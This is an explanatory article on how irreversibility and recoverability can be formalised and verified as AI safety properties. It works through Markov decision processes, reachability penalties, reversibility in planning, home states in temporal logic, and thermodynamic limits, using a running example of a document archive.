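# Irreversibility and recoverability as AI safety properties that can be verified

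## What would it mean to prove that an AI system does nothing irreversible?

An action is irreversible when no later action can restore the previous situation. Many proposals for safe AI call for systems to avoid such actions so that people can still correct mistakes. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that misunderstands a request and deletes all the files, and identifies controlling side effects as one way to reduce the impact of errors.

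To prove that an AI system does nothing irreversible, someone has to describe how its actions affect the world, define what counts as undoing them, and supply a method for checking the system against both.

### The parts of a guarantee

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a general framework for proofs of this kind. They argue that finding no problems in testing is weak evidence that none exist, noting that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release and users still found ways around its safeguards within a day. They therefore ask for a quantitative guarantee backed by a proof or a sound bound.

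A guarantee that an AI system does nothing irreversible has three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions change the world. The *safety specification* states precisely which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* is a procedure that proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. Verifiers range from ad hoc tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. The guarantee holds only relative to the model. If the model leaves out backup failures, for example, a proof that files are safe assumes that backups never fail. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and to err on the pessimistic side where feasible.

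In their formal version, a specification assigns a number to each pair of a policy $\pi$ (the rule by which the system acts) and a world model $m$:

$$\psi(\pi, m) \in [0,1]$$

The verifier computes or estimates a number for the system, and the system passes if that number falls in a permissible range. For irreversibility, the number could be the probability that the system never enters a state from which it cannot return, and the permissible range could be 0.999 to 1.

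Dalrymple and colleagues also insist that a system must be able to satisfy a specification completely, because of what they call optimisation pressure. When a capable system pushes a measure ever higher, the measure tends to diverge from what people meant by it. If the system can fully satisfy the specification, it has no reason to keep pushing after that. For example, a system can fully satisfy "Keep the chance of getting the files back at 95% or more", but in practice it can never fully satisfy "Make the files as recoverable as possible", since it can always make another backup.

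A specification can take forms other than a reward function, the score that a learning agent tries to maximise. It can be a formula in a probabilistic temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time and how likely it is. Dalrymple and colleagues name probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) as one candidate. A specification can also be a set of inequalities between probabilities of reaching certain states. Both forms suit recoverability, because "there is still a way back, and it works at least 95% of the time" is a claim about time, possibility and probability.

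Most of this is still a research aim. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority but says that sound abstractions of physical laws are still hard to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents learned world models that are open to formal analysis as a vision for the next generation of agents. The largest test of the idea may be *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose aims have since narrowed. In the programme's revised thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), its director, Ammann, explained that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a verifying "gatekeeper" had become less likely. The programme cancelled its machine-learning strand, moved £18m into tools for modelling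 and verification, and made cybersecurity its first field of application. It kept the three parts of the approach. Ammann's example of a specification is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

### States, actions and the archive example

The usual world model in work on irreversibility is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state:

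$$p(s' \mid s, a)$$

This is the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. It doesn't depend on how the world reached $s$. In an MDP, the agent sees the whole state and these probabilities are known. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow more general models, in which the agent sees only part of the state, or the exact probabilities are unknown and the model gives a set of possible ones.

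A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In an MDP it can be as simple as a probability for each action in each state:

$$\pi(a \mid s)$$

A model with three states is enough to show most of the difficulties. An AI system manages a folder of documents. In state H, the documents are in place. In state C, they are gone from the folder, but one backup exists. In state X, the documents and the backup are both gone, and no transition leads from X to another state.

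| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| H (documents in place) | wait | H |
| H | archive | C |
| H | delete | X |
| C (one backup) | restore | H with probability 0.98, X with probability 0.02 |
| C | wait | C with probability 0.99, X with probability 0.01 |
| X (nothing left) | any | X |

Whether the agent can get the documents back is a matter of *reachability*: the highest probability, over all policies, of getting from one state to another. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write it as

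$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} P\big(N_{\pi}(x;y) < \infty\big)$$

where $N_{\pi}(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from $x$ to $y$, and is infinite if it never arrives. From C, the best policy for reaching H is to restore at once, so $R(C;H) = 0.98$. Waiting one step first would lower the chance to $0.99 \times 0.98 \approx 0.970$. From X the reachability of H is 0. Krakovna and colleagues also use a discounted version, in which every step on the way costs a fixed fraction of the value; at a discount factor of 0.9 the single restoring step turns 0.98 into 0.882.

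Because the formula takes a maximum over policies, reachability describes what the best policy could do, regardless of what the agent does. An agent that archives the documents and then waits forever will eventually lose the backup, but the reachability of H stays at 0.98 until the loss.

### Why irreversibility, and not a list of harms?

Irreversibility appeals to people who write specifications because it seems to spare them from listing everything a system must not do. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, gives the example of a robot asked to carry a box across a room. The person asking also wants it not to break the vase in its path, scratch the furniture or bump into people. Writing down all such constraints is laborious, and the resulting list is brittle because the robot will meet situations its author never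 thought of. Measuring reachability doesn't require such a list. For example, we can compute from the table above that $R(C;H)$ is 0.98 without knowing what the documents contain.

That is also its weakness, since the same calculation does not account for whether anybody wants the documents back. An irreversible action may be trivial, and a reversible one may do serious harm while it lasts. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes of reversibility. It therefore offers the classes as a complement to judgements of severity and limits on authorisation, not as a replacement for them.

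Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two examples. In one, an agent has to get from A to B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette. By default, each agent will break something it cannot put back together. People want the first agent to walk around the vase, even though that takes a little longer, and the second to break the eggs, because the task requires it.

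Reachability alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because both have a state where something is intact, a state where it is broken, and no path from the broken state back to the intact one. The cases differ in what people want, which is the information the criterion was supposed to do without. That information has to be added somewhere, and the options differ mainly in where they add it.

### Constraints and penalties

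One option is to let the task decide, by way of a penalty. Leike and colleagues had suggested a "reversibility regularizer", a term in the agent's training objective that discourages irreversible actions. Krakovna and colleagues give such a term a general form. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the new state deviates from a *baseline* (a comparison state, such as the agent's starting state), and $\beta$ sets how heavily that deviation counts. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the few seconds gained by walking through it, and the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs. A constraint never to make the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette however large the reward, which is why Krakovna and colleagues find constraints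 too inflexible for a general criterion.

That flexibility is a problem for anyone who wants a proof, because for any fixed $\beta$, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for an irreversible action. Suppose that in the archive example deleting earns a reward of 10 for the disk space it frees, while archiving earns 4. With H as the baseline and $1 - R(s;H)$ as the deviation, deleting has a deviation of 1 and archiving has one of 0.02. Over a single step at $\beta = 5$, deleting scores 5 and archiving 3.9, so the agent deletes. At $\beta = 8$ the scores are 2 and 3.84, so it archives. The switch comes at a $\beta$ of about 6.1. If disk space then becomes scarce and the reward for deleting rises to 20, the switch moves to about 16.3, and an agent with $\beta = 8$ goes back to deleting, even though nothing about the documents has changed.

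By contrast, the constraint "take no action after which the chance of getting back to H is below 0.95" rules out deletion however large the reward for it. A verifier can check the constraint against the table without knowing the rewards.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a constraint usually cannot be rewritten as a reward. For the objective "maximise one reward, provided that another reaches a threshold", no single reward function ranks policies in the same order, except in degenerate cases such as when every policy meets the threshold. They call the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state" *modal*, because it concerns what is possible along the way, and an agent can satisfy it without ever returning. For any one environment, there is a reward function that ranks all policies as the instruction does, but no single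 reward function does so in every environment.

Skalse and Abate add that, to build the reward for a given environment, a designer would have to list every state from which the starting state can be reached. They count this against reward functions, because the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for environments that nobody has mapped. The objection is much weaker in the guaranteed-safe framework, because the verifier has a world model from the outset and its purpose is to work out which states have a way back.

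Skalse and Abate's theorem concerns reward functions that must rank *all* policies correctly, including bad ones. If the reward function only has to rank one desired policy highest, and that policy is a fixed choice of action for each state, a suitable reward always exists. Training on a penalty may well produce an agent that behaves as it should, but it doesn't produce the evidence needed to verify that. Developers can train on a penalty and then have the verifier check a constraint, since the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues doesn't depend on how a system was made.

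### What counts as getting back

A constraint against irreversible actions can permit making an omelette only if "undo" means something other than restoring the kitchen to its exact earlier state. Three meanings of "undo" are in use, and they lead to different conclusions.

The strictest test is *return to an earlier state*, which requires that after the action, the agent can reach the exact state it left with probability 1. Archiving fails because it can be reversed with a probability of only 0.98. Deleting fails too, so the test doesn't distinguish between them, which makes it hard to use. The gridworld of Leike and colleagues shows the same problem without any chance involved. A box blocks the agent's way to the goal. On the short route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can later push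 it back. The designers wanted the agent to take the longer route. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that after pushing the box back, the agent is on the other side of it, so the agent can't return to the exact starting state on either route.

*Keeping options* measures how much of what was possible before is still possible. Pushing the box into the corner rules out every arrangement in which it stands elsewhere, while pushing it to the right rules out far fewer. Krakovna and colleagues turn this comparison into a number, relative reachability. In the archive example, the agent can reach only X after deletion. After archiving, it can still reach all three states, and the only loss is the 2% risk on the way to H. This meaning lets us grade losses by size, which the exact-return test cannot do, but the cook's use of the eggs still counts as a loss.

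*Recovery at bounded risk and cost* requires that the agent be able to reach one of a set of acceptable states, rather than the exact earlier state, with at least a stated probability and within a stated time or cost. People agree on the set beforehand. It can include a kitchen with an omelette and no eggs but exclude a room with a broken vase. This property therefore depends on a description of the outcomes people would be content with. Whether that description is much shorter than a list of harms depends on the case. For a folder of documents it is one state, but for a household it could be very long. The cost limit matters because a way back can exist but require too many resources to use. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) argues for this reason that a yes-or-no answer about reversibility is not always a sufficient safety signal, and proposes that an agent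 should ask a human before taking an action it cannot undo within an acceptable budget.

If H is the only acceptable state and the required probability is 0.95, archiving passes and deleting fails, as most people would want. If the required probability is 0.99, archiving fails too. The MDP doesn't determine which threshold is right. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that such risk criteria should ideally come from collective deliberation.

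## When does an action count as reversible in a formal model?

Researchers in AI planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, defined exactly what it means to undo an action well before Leike and colleagues built the idea into a test for learning agents. In *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008) consider an agent that has carried out some actions and wants to return to the state it was in just before them. They call a sequence of actions that achieves this a *reverse plan*. Unlike the goal in ordinary planning, the state to return to is in general not known in advance, so the plan has to work for whatever state the agent started from.

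Whether a reverse plan exists depends on which actions the model contains. *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring*, an earlier paper by the same authors, illustrates its notation with a puppy that gets wet when put into water and dry when toweled. The model has no action for taking the puppy out of the water. Drying the puppy is irreversible within the model, because the only way to make it wet again leaves it in the water for good. A verifier working with too short a list of actions will find too many actions irreversible, which is at least a cautious mistake. If the list contains a restore command that doesn't work in practice, the verifier will make the opposite mistake and treat irreversible actions as reversible.

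### One undo plan, or one for each state

Much of this work uses STRIPS, a notation in which a state is the set of facts that are true in it. An action has a precondition (facts that must be true beforehand), a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. All other facts stay the same. An action $a$ is reversible in a state $s$ if, after $a$ is taken in $s$, some sequence of actions leads back to exactly $s$. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that call software tools, still starts from this definition.

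An action usually applies in many states, and different states may need different undo plans. The following example takes its structure from one in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* by Daum, Torralba and colleagues. Its two facts are *filed* (the document is in the folder) and *public* (outsiders can open the folder). For now, every action always succeeds.

| Action | Precondition | Adds | Deletes |
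|---|---|---|---|
| archive | filed | nothing | filed |
| restore and publish | none | filed, public | nothing |
| restore and lock | none | filed | public |

"Restore and publish" returns an archived folder to its exact earlier state if it was public before archiving, and "restore and lock" does so if it was private. No single sequence works in both cases, because the last restoring action makes the folder public or private regardless of its earlier setting.

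Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, separate the two properties by the order of the quantifiers. Write $a(s)$ for the state that results from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\rho$ for a reverse plan. An action is *universally reversible* if every state in which it applies has some reverse plan:

$$\forall s\ \exists \rho:\ \rho(a(s)) = s$$

It is *universally uniformly reversible* if one reverse plan works for all of them:

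$$\exists \rho\ \forall s:\ \rho(a(s)) = s$$

Archiving has the first property but not the second. Eiter and colleagues had already required reverse plans to work in this uniform way. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) named the property and placed it in a general definition that can also be limited to states that meet a condition. Archiving is uniformly reversible on the states where the folder is public, and also on those where it is private. Every state meets one of these two conditions, so archiving is universally reversible, with a different plan for each condition.

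Chrpa and colleagues prove a simple test for the uniform property. Suppose that an action changes only variables in its precondition, and that every variable has at least two possible values. Then one undo plan works in every state exactly when there is an undo plan that involves only the variables in the precondition. Both restoring actions above set *public*, which isn't in the precondition of archiving, so archiving fails the test. Their example is a truck on one-way roads. Driving from A to B can be undone by driving from B to C and then from C to A, wherever the packages are. If each location has room for only one truck, the detour also requires C to be free. That requirement isn't in the precondition for driving from A to B, so the same plan no longer works in every state.

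A uniform undo plan is more useful in practice because engineers can write it down and test it beforehand, and whoever carries it out doesn't need to know the earlier state. In *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues extend reversibility from single actions to action templates, such as "load a package onto a truck". They show that if one instance of a template, with distinct objects filled in, is universally uniformly reversible, then so is the whole template. A proof for one document would then cover any number of documents.

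Without uniformity, the agent has to find out which undo plan it needs. In the example, it can check *public* after archiving, because archiving leaves that fact unchanged. If archiving also locked the folder, the public and private cases would both end in the same state, an empty locked folder. Archiving would still be universally reversible, because each earlier state would have its own undo plan, but the agent couldn't tell from the current state which plan to use. The method of Daum and colleagues checks each possible earlier value of such an overwritten fact separately. A positive result therefore establishes that an agent can return to the earlier state if it remembers that state, but an agent with no record of it has to guess which plan to use.

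Daum and colleagues also distinguish actions that can be undone in every *reachable* state from actions that can be undone in every state the notation allows. In a model of a bartending robot, grasping a glass undoes putting it down. But the notation also allows an impossible state in which the robot is holding the glass while the glass stands on the table. If the robot puts the glass down in that state, grasping it again does not restore the state. Their basic test covers all states, so it would not count putting the glass down as reversible until someone adds the rule that a glass is never in both places.

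They also define a looser property. An action is *rectifiable* if the agent can always reach a state in which every fact that was true before the action is true again, possibly along with others. This makes sense when no goal or precondition requires a fact to be false, since extra facts then do no harm. In the folder example, "restore and publish" rectifies archiving in every state, including the one where the folder was private. In that case, it brings the document back but also lets outsiders read it. Privacy requires "outsiders can read the document" to be false, so the assumption behind rectifiability doesn't hold there.

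### When the way back can fail

Reversibility is harder to define when outcomes depend on chance, because the action and each step back can have several outcomes. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) defines two versions for this case. An action is *weakly reversible* if the agent has some chance of getting back to the earlier state from each of the action's outcomes. It is *strongly reversible* if the agent is certain to get back eventually from each outcome, provided that every possible result of an action has a non-zero chance each time the agent tries it. In a finite MDP, strong reversibility is equivalent to returning with probability 1, which is what "reversible" means here.

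Their example is airing a room by opening a window and a door. Closing the window in the draught may break it, and the model has no action that repairs a broken window, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. If the window always closes safely when the door is shut, airing is strongly reversible from a state where both are closed, because the agent can keep trying to shut the door until it succeeds and then close the window.

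Whether an action is reversible depends on where a failed attempt to undo it leads. In the archive example, a failed attempt to restore destroys the backup, so the agent gets one try. If a failed attempt left the backup intact, the chance of success would be 0.98 after one attempt, 0.9996 after two and 0.999992 after three, approaching 1 with further attempts. Archiving would then be reversible in the strict sense, although a single attempt would be no more reliable than before.

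An action can be reversible even if its outcome is random. In an example from Eiter and colleagues, an agent throws a block that may land anywhere. Throwing is fully reversible because the agent can pick the block up wherever it landed and carry it back.

Here is which actions in the archive example count as reversible under each definition. H is the state with the documents in place, C the state with one backup, and X the state with nothing left.

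| Action | Taken in | Highest probability of getting back to that state | Weakly reversible | Strongly reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | H | 1 | yes | yes |
| archive | H | 0.98 | yes | no |
| delete | H | 0 | no | no |
| restore | C | 0.98 | no | no |
| wait | C | 0.99 | no | no |
| any | X | 1 | yes | yes |

Archiving and restoring have the same probability of return, but only archiving is weakly reversible. Weak reversibility requires a way back from every outcome, however unlikely, whereas the probability in the third column averages over outcomes. Archiving always leads to C, and there is a way back from C to H. Restoring leads to either H or X. The agent can get back to C from H by archiving again, but it can't get back from X.

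Two other rows look odd because these definitions compare the state after an action only with the state just before it. Waiting in C is irreversible because the backup may decay, so a rule against irreversible actions would forbid every action in C. In X, every action is perfectly reversible because nothing is left to lose.

### Home states

A specification that covers a system's whole run, not just one step, can name a *home state*, which is a state the system can reach from every state it can get into. The term is standard in the theory of Petri nets, models in which tokens move between places and a state is a distribution of the tokens. A Petri net is called reversible if its initial state is a home state, but a later state can be a home state even if the initial one isn't. For example, a machine whose seal breaks when someone first switches it on can never return to its sealed initial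 state, but it may always be able to return to idle.

In the archive example, H is not a home state, because the agent cannot reach it from X. The only home state is X, in which everything is lost. The agent can reach X from H by deleting, and from C by waiting until the backup fails. Because a home state can be a bad one, the specification has to name a state that people would want to return to.

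Daum and colleagues prove that the initial state is a home state, meaning the agent can return to it from every reachable state, if and only if every action can be undone in every reachable state where it applies. If every action has an undo plan, the agent can return to the start by undoing its steps one at a time. Conversely, if the agent can always return to the start, it can undo any action by going back and repeating the steps that led to the state before the action. Their proof concerns models without chance, but it carries over to finite MDPs if every return has probability 1, since an agent that reaches a different state while repeating its steps can return to the start and try again.

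Making the initial state a home state therefore bans every irreversible action, including making an omelette. Designers who find this too strict can choose a later state as the home state or allow exceptions. Daum and colleagues mention a planner for spacecraft control that could use irreversible actions only to repair failures.

### Why the formula needs branching time

Computation tree logic (CTL), the logic from which the probabilistic PCTL derives, expresses the home-state property in a short formula:

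$$\mathbf{AG}\,\mathbf{EF}\ \textit{home}$$

A stands for "on all paths", G for "at every moment", E for "there is a path" and F for "at some point from now on". The formula therefore means that, whatever happens, at every moment there is some way to continue that leads home. CTL is a *branching-time* logic because its formulas can refer at each moment to the different ways events could continue.

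A system satisfies a formula of *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which is also widely used in verification, if each of its runs satisfies the formula on its own. No LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF *home*. This can be shown with two simplified systems that have no failures or deletion. In the first, the agent can wait or archive in H, and wait or restore in C. The second is the same except that restoring is impossible. Every run of the second system, such as archiving and then waiting forever, is also a run of the first, so any LTL formula that holds for the first also holds for the second. But AG EF *home* holds only for the first, because H is not a home state in the second.

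The nearest LTL formula is GF *home*, which requires the agent to return home again and again. Both systems violate it, since an agent in either can archive and then wait forever. Skalse and Abate's term "modal" marks the same difference between returning and being able to return. Because of this difference, a verifier can't tell from a log of an agent's actions, however long, whether the agent could have gone back at each point. For that, the verifier needs a model of the actions the agent did not take.

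EF is satisfied by any path with a non-zero probability, even one in a million, so AG EF *home* may look like a weak guarantee. In a finite MDP it is a strong one. Suppose that a path home exists from every reachable state. Then there is a policy, a number of steps $n$ and a probability $p > 0$ such that the policy gets home within $n$ steps with probability at least $p$, wherever it starts. If it fails, it has landed in another state with a path home and can try again. The chance of still being away after $k$ rounds of $n$ steps is at most

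$$(1-p)^k$$

which tends to 0 as $k$ grows. For a single action, a chance of return and certainty of return are different things, as archiving shows. Once *every* reachable state must have a way home, they coincide.

### Communicating models, often called ergodic

An MDP is *communicating* if every state can be reached from every other under some policy, which makes every state a home state. This adds little to requiring that the initial state be a home state. Under that requirement, any reachable state can lead back to the start and from there to any other reachable state, so the reachable part of the model is already communicating.

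Work on reinforcement learning often calls this property "ergodic". Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define an ergodic MDP in this way and paraphrase the condition informally as one in which any mistake can be forgiven eventually. They point out that most methods by which an agent explores an unknown environment assume ergodicity, and that it rarely holds in practice. A robot helicopter that has crashed while learning to fly cannot recover on its own. (They also use "home state" for the state an agent sets out from, whether or not the agent can always get back to it.)

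Others use "ergodic" more strictly. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives a classical definition under which an MDP is ergodic if the system keeps revisiting every state under every fixed choice of one action per state. The simplified archive system with restoring is communicating, because the agent can always move between H and C, but it isn't ergodic in this sense, because an agent that always waits stays where it is. The stricter property would guarantee that the agent returns whatever policy it follows, which is far more than recoverability requires. "Ergodic" in a safety argument could therefore mean that the agent is always able to return, or that it is certain to return under any policy.

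### How likely, how fast and at what cost

None of these definitions measures how soon recovery is likely. Suppose a different backup system never loses anything, but each attempt to restore succeeds with probability 0.001 and takes an hour. Archiving is then reversible with probability 1, H is a home state if the agent cannot delete, and the reachable part of the model is communicating. The expected wait is 1,000 hours, and the chance of recovering the documents within a day is about 2.4%. Most people would choose the original backup, which returns the documents in one step with probability 0.98 but fails all of these tests.

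An action can count as reversible even when undoing it uses up resources, because the model may not track them. Daum and colleagues classify a flight in a standard planning problem as universally undoable because the aeroplane can refuel, fly back and refuel again. This restores the original state, with the aeroplane in the same city and the same amount of fuel in its tank. The model does not record the fuel that the two flights burned.

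Moldovan and Abbeel consider requiring return with probability 1 too restrictive for most environments, because there is typically a very small chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system. They instead let the user choose the required probability of return.

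## Why can no real action be reversed exactly?

In a planning model, the earlier state is a short list of facts, and an undo plan can restore all of them. But if "the earlier state" means the complete condition of the physical world, down to every molecule and log entry, then no action can be undone, and neither can the changes that occur while an agent does nothing. Heat, chance and history each rule out an exact return, for unrelated reasons.

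### Heat

Physicists had to decide what "undone" means when they formulated the second law of thermodynamics, according to which the total entropy of a system and its surroundings never falls. Uffink (2018), in *Bluff your way in the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, separates several meanings of "irreversible" and suggests the word *irrecoverability* for the one that Max Planck considered the essence of the law. Write $s$ for the state of a system and $Z$ for the state of everything around it. A process that leads from $\langle s_i, Z_i\rangle$ to $\langle s_f, Z_f\rangle$ is recoverable if some process leads back:

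$$\langle s_f, Z_f \rangle \longrightarrow \langle s_i, Z_i \rangle$$

Like a reverse plan, a recovery process doesn't have to retrace the original steps, but it has to restore the surroundings as well as the system. Planck also required the process to be available in the actual world, not merely permitted by a theory, which a verifier can't establish from a model alone.

This requirement has an exact counterpart in terms of entropy. Sagawa (2017), in *Second law, entropy production, and reversibility in thermodynamics of information*, defines the entropy production of a process as

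$$\Sigma = \Delta S - \frac{Q}{T}$$

where $\Delta S$ is the change in the system's entropy and $Q$ is the heat it absorbs from surroundings at temperature $T$. A process is thermodynamically reversible exactly when $\Sigma = 0$. Under reasonable assumptions, such a process has to be infinitely slow, so anything that finishes in a finite time has $\Sigma > 0$. When an agent restores a folder from a backup, the disk may hold the same files as before, but the computer has turned electricity into heat, and no later process can reverse that without leaving some other trace. Waiting doesn't avoid the problem, because an idle computer gives off heat too.

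Erasing information has a minimum heat cost of its own, known as Landauer's principle. To erase a bit is to set a memory to 0 whatever it held before. If the memory was equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and storing either takes the same energy, erasing it releases at least

$$k_B T \ln 2$$

of heat, where $k_B$ is the Boltzmann constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to

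$$1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 2.87 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

For a gigabyte of such bits ($8 \times 10^9$ of them), the minimum is about $2.3 \times 10^{-11}$ joules. Van Rooyen (2026), in *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders*, puts the energy use of a current AI chip at around $10^{-12}$ joules per operation, so the minimum for the whole gigabyte is about the energy of 23 operations. Experiments have come close to Landauer's minimum. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, stored one bit in the position of a single trapped particle and found that the average heat released fell to this minimum as they erased the bit more slowly. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports agreement with this minimum within two standard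 deviations for small magnets.

A file's contents can be lost even when the erasure is thermodynamically reversible, so it doesn't follow that deletion is irreversible because of this heat. Sagawa shows that an infinitely slow erasure produces no entropy overall and is therefore thermodynamically reversible. It remains logically irreversible, meaning that nobody can tell from the resulting 0 whether the memory held 0 or 1. *The (absence of a) relationship between thermodynamic and logical reversibility* argues more generally that neither kind of reversibility implies the other. Running the slow erasure backwards restores only the original probabilities, so the memory again holds 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the owner of a deleted document would get back random bits.

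So the document is lost because no record of it remains, not because deleting it released heat. Sagawa notes that any logically irreversible computation becomes reversible if the computer keeps a copy of the input, as a backup does. The thermodynamic argument is correct, but it applies equally to deleting the only copy and to deleting one of two copies.

### Chance

Even if heat doesn't count and the state is only a box's position, a robot that pushes the box back in a real room will miss by a little. In the gridworld of Leike and colleagues, by contrast, a box can return to exactly the square it left. If the robot's error along one direction follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 mm, the probability that the box ends up at exactly its old position is 0, as it is for any single point under a continuous distribution. Further attempts don't help, because each also has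 probability 0 of succeeding.

Mathematicians face the same problem whenever they study random processes on a continuous space, because the probability of moving to any given point is zero. The French lecture notes *Processus aléatoires et applications* (2024) therefore use regions, rather than single points, to define what it means for such a process to be able to get everywhere. For the same reason, Bisewski, Crommelin and Mandjes (2019) refer to returns to a *set* of states in *Rare Event Simulation for Steady-State Probabilities via Recurrency Cycles*.

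Digital states escape this argument. A file is a finite string of bits, and a copy can match it perfectly. Here the obstacle is failure. Suppose each attempt to restore the documents succeeds with probability 0.98, destroys the backup with probability 0.0001, and otherwise leaves the backup intact so that the agent can try again. The chance of eventually succeeding is

$$\frac{0.98}{0.98 + 0.0001} \approx 0.9999$$

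As long as some permanent failure is possible at each attempt, unlimited retries still leave the return probability below 1.

A designer can of course write a model without permanent failures, in which the return probability is exactly 1. But the model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for this: if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved over $n$ steps holds in the real world with probability at least

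$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With $\epsilon$ at one in a million, this lower bound is 0.99 over 10,000 steps and about 0.37 over a million steps, though the true probability may be much higher. As long as $\epsilon$ is above zero, a proof about the model cannot give certainty about the world.

### History

Even with perfect hardware and no noise, no action can be reversed exactly, because time passes. If we add a clock to the archive example, each state records both where the documents are and the number of steps so far. Every action, including waiting, then leads from step $t$ to step $t+1$, and no action leads back. In the original model, an agent that waited in H returned to H with probability 1. With the clock, every action in every state has a return probability of 0, so waiting while the folder is intact scores the same as deleting it.

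A log that only grows has the same effect as a clock. So do people's memories, and so does whatever other people do in the meantime. A colleague who finds the folder empty may write a replacement, and restoring the originals will not take back that afternoon's work. (Some of these changes would have happened whatever the agent did, which is why the choice of baseline matters.)

Whether a surviving record prevents a reversal depends on what belongs to the state. Zurek (2018), in *Quantum Reversibility Is Relative, Or Do Quantum Measurements Reset Initial Conditions?*, considers an instrument that measures a system and a memory that keeps a copy of the result. In classical physics, the system and the instrument can both return to how they were before the measurement while the memory keeps its copy, but the three together have not returned because the memory has changed. In quantum physics,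 the copy can prevent even the system itself from returning, except when it is in a state that the measurement leaves undisturbed. Zurek describes everyday objects as already being in such states, so the classical answer applies to a folder of documents. A log entry doesn't stop anyone restoring the files, and it makes the restoration incomplete only if the log is part of the state to be restored.

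Another reason to exclude the log is that an agent could otherwise bring the world closer to its earlier state by deleting the record of what it had done. People need that record to correct the agent's mistakes.

Under the strict reading, the rule "take no irreversible action" therefore forbids everything. A verifier would reject a system that does nothing along with one that wipes every disk it finds. Penalizing irreversible actions would be just as useless, because every action at every step would incur the same penalty, leaving the ranking of actions unchanged over any fixed number of steps.

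### Declaring which differences matter

Scientists who ran into this problem solved it by loosening their definition of "the same." Sagawa points out that conventional thermodynamics counts only macroscopic effects on the outside world. Theorists studying random processes replaced points with sets. A safety specification can likewise group states or define a tolerance region around the target.

Grouping states means choosing an *abstraction*, a simpler model that treats many detailed states as one. Computers already depend on one: a stored 0 corresponds to an enormous number of different physical conditions of the memory, and nobody minds which of them is the actual one. Write $\alpha(s)$ for the group that state $s$ belongs to. To return to $y$ is then to reach any state in the same group, and the reachability from $x$ becomes

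$$R_\alpha(x;y) = \max_\pi P\big(\pi \text{ leads from } x \text{ to some } z \text{ with } \alpha(z)=\alpha(y)\big)$$

Some groupings are unsafe because they merge states that look alike now but have different futures. Suppose someone decides that only the existence of the documents matters and merges H, where they are in the folder, with C, where a single backup is left. Archiving then counts as no change. But documents in H stay there for as long as the agent waits, whereas the backup in C fails with probability 0.01 per step and has only a 37% chance of lasting 100 steps.

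The standard condition that prevents this is *bisimulation*. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes two states as equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group of equivalent states with the same probability. H and C are not equivalent, since waiting leads to X with probability 0 from one and 0.01 from the other. But even a negligible difference in probability breaks equivalence, so two backups that fail at rates of 0.01 and 0.010001 are not equivalent either. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) therefore replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance between states that changes smoothly with the probabilities.

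If a grouping is only approximately right, the verifier needs to know how wrong its answer can be. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods that replace a continuous model with a finite one and bound the resulting error. One kind of bound limits how much the two models can differ in their probability of meeting the specification. If the return probability is 0.98 in the finite model and the bound is 0.01, it is at least 0.97 in the continuous model.

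For quantities such as position, a *tolerance region* is often more natural, in which the agent has returned if it gets within a stated distance of the target. The robot's box had a return probability of 0 because the tolerance was 0, but it comes back within 1 mm of its old place with probability 0.68, within 2 mm with probability 0.95 and within 3 mm with probability 0.997.

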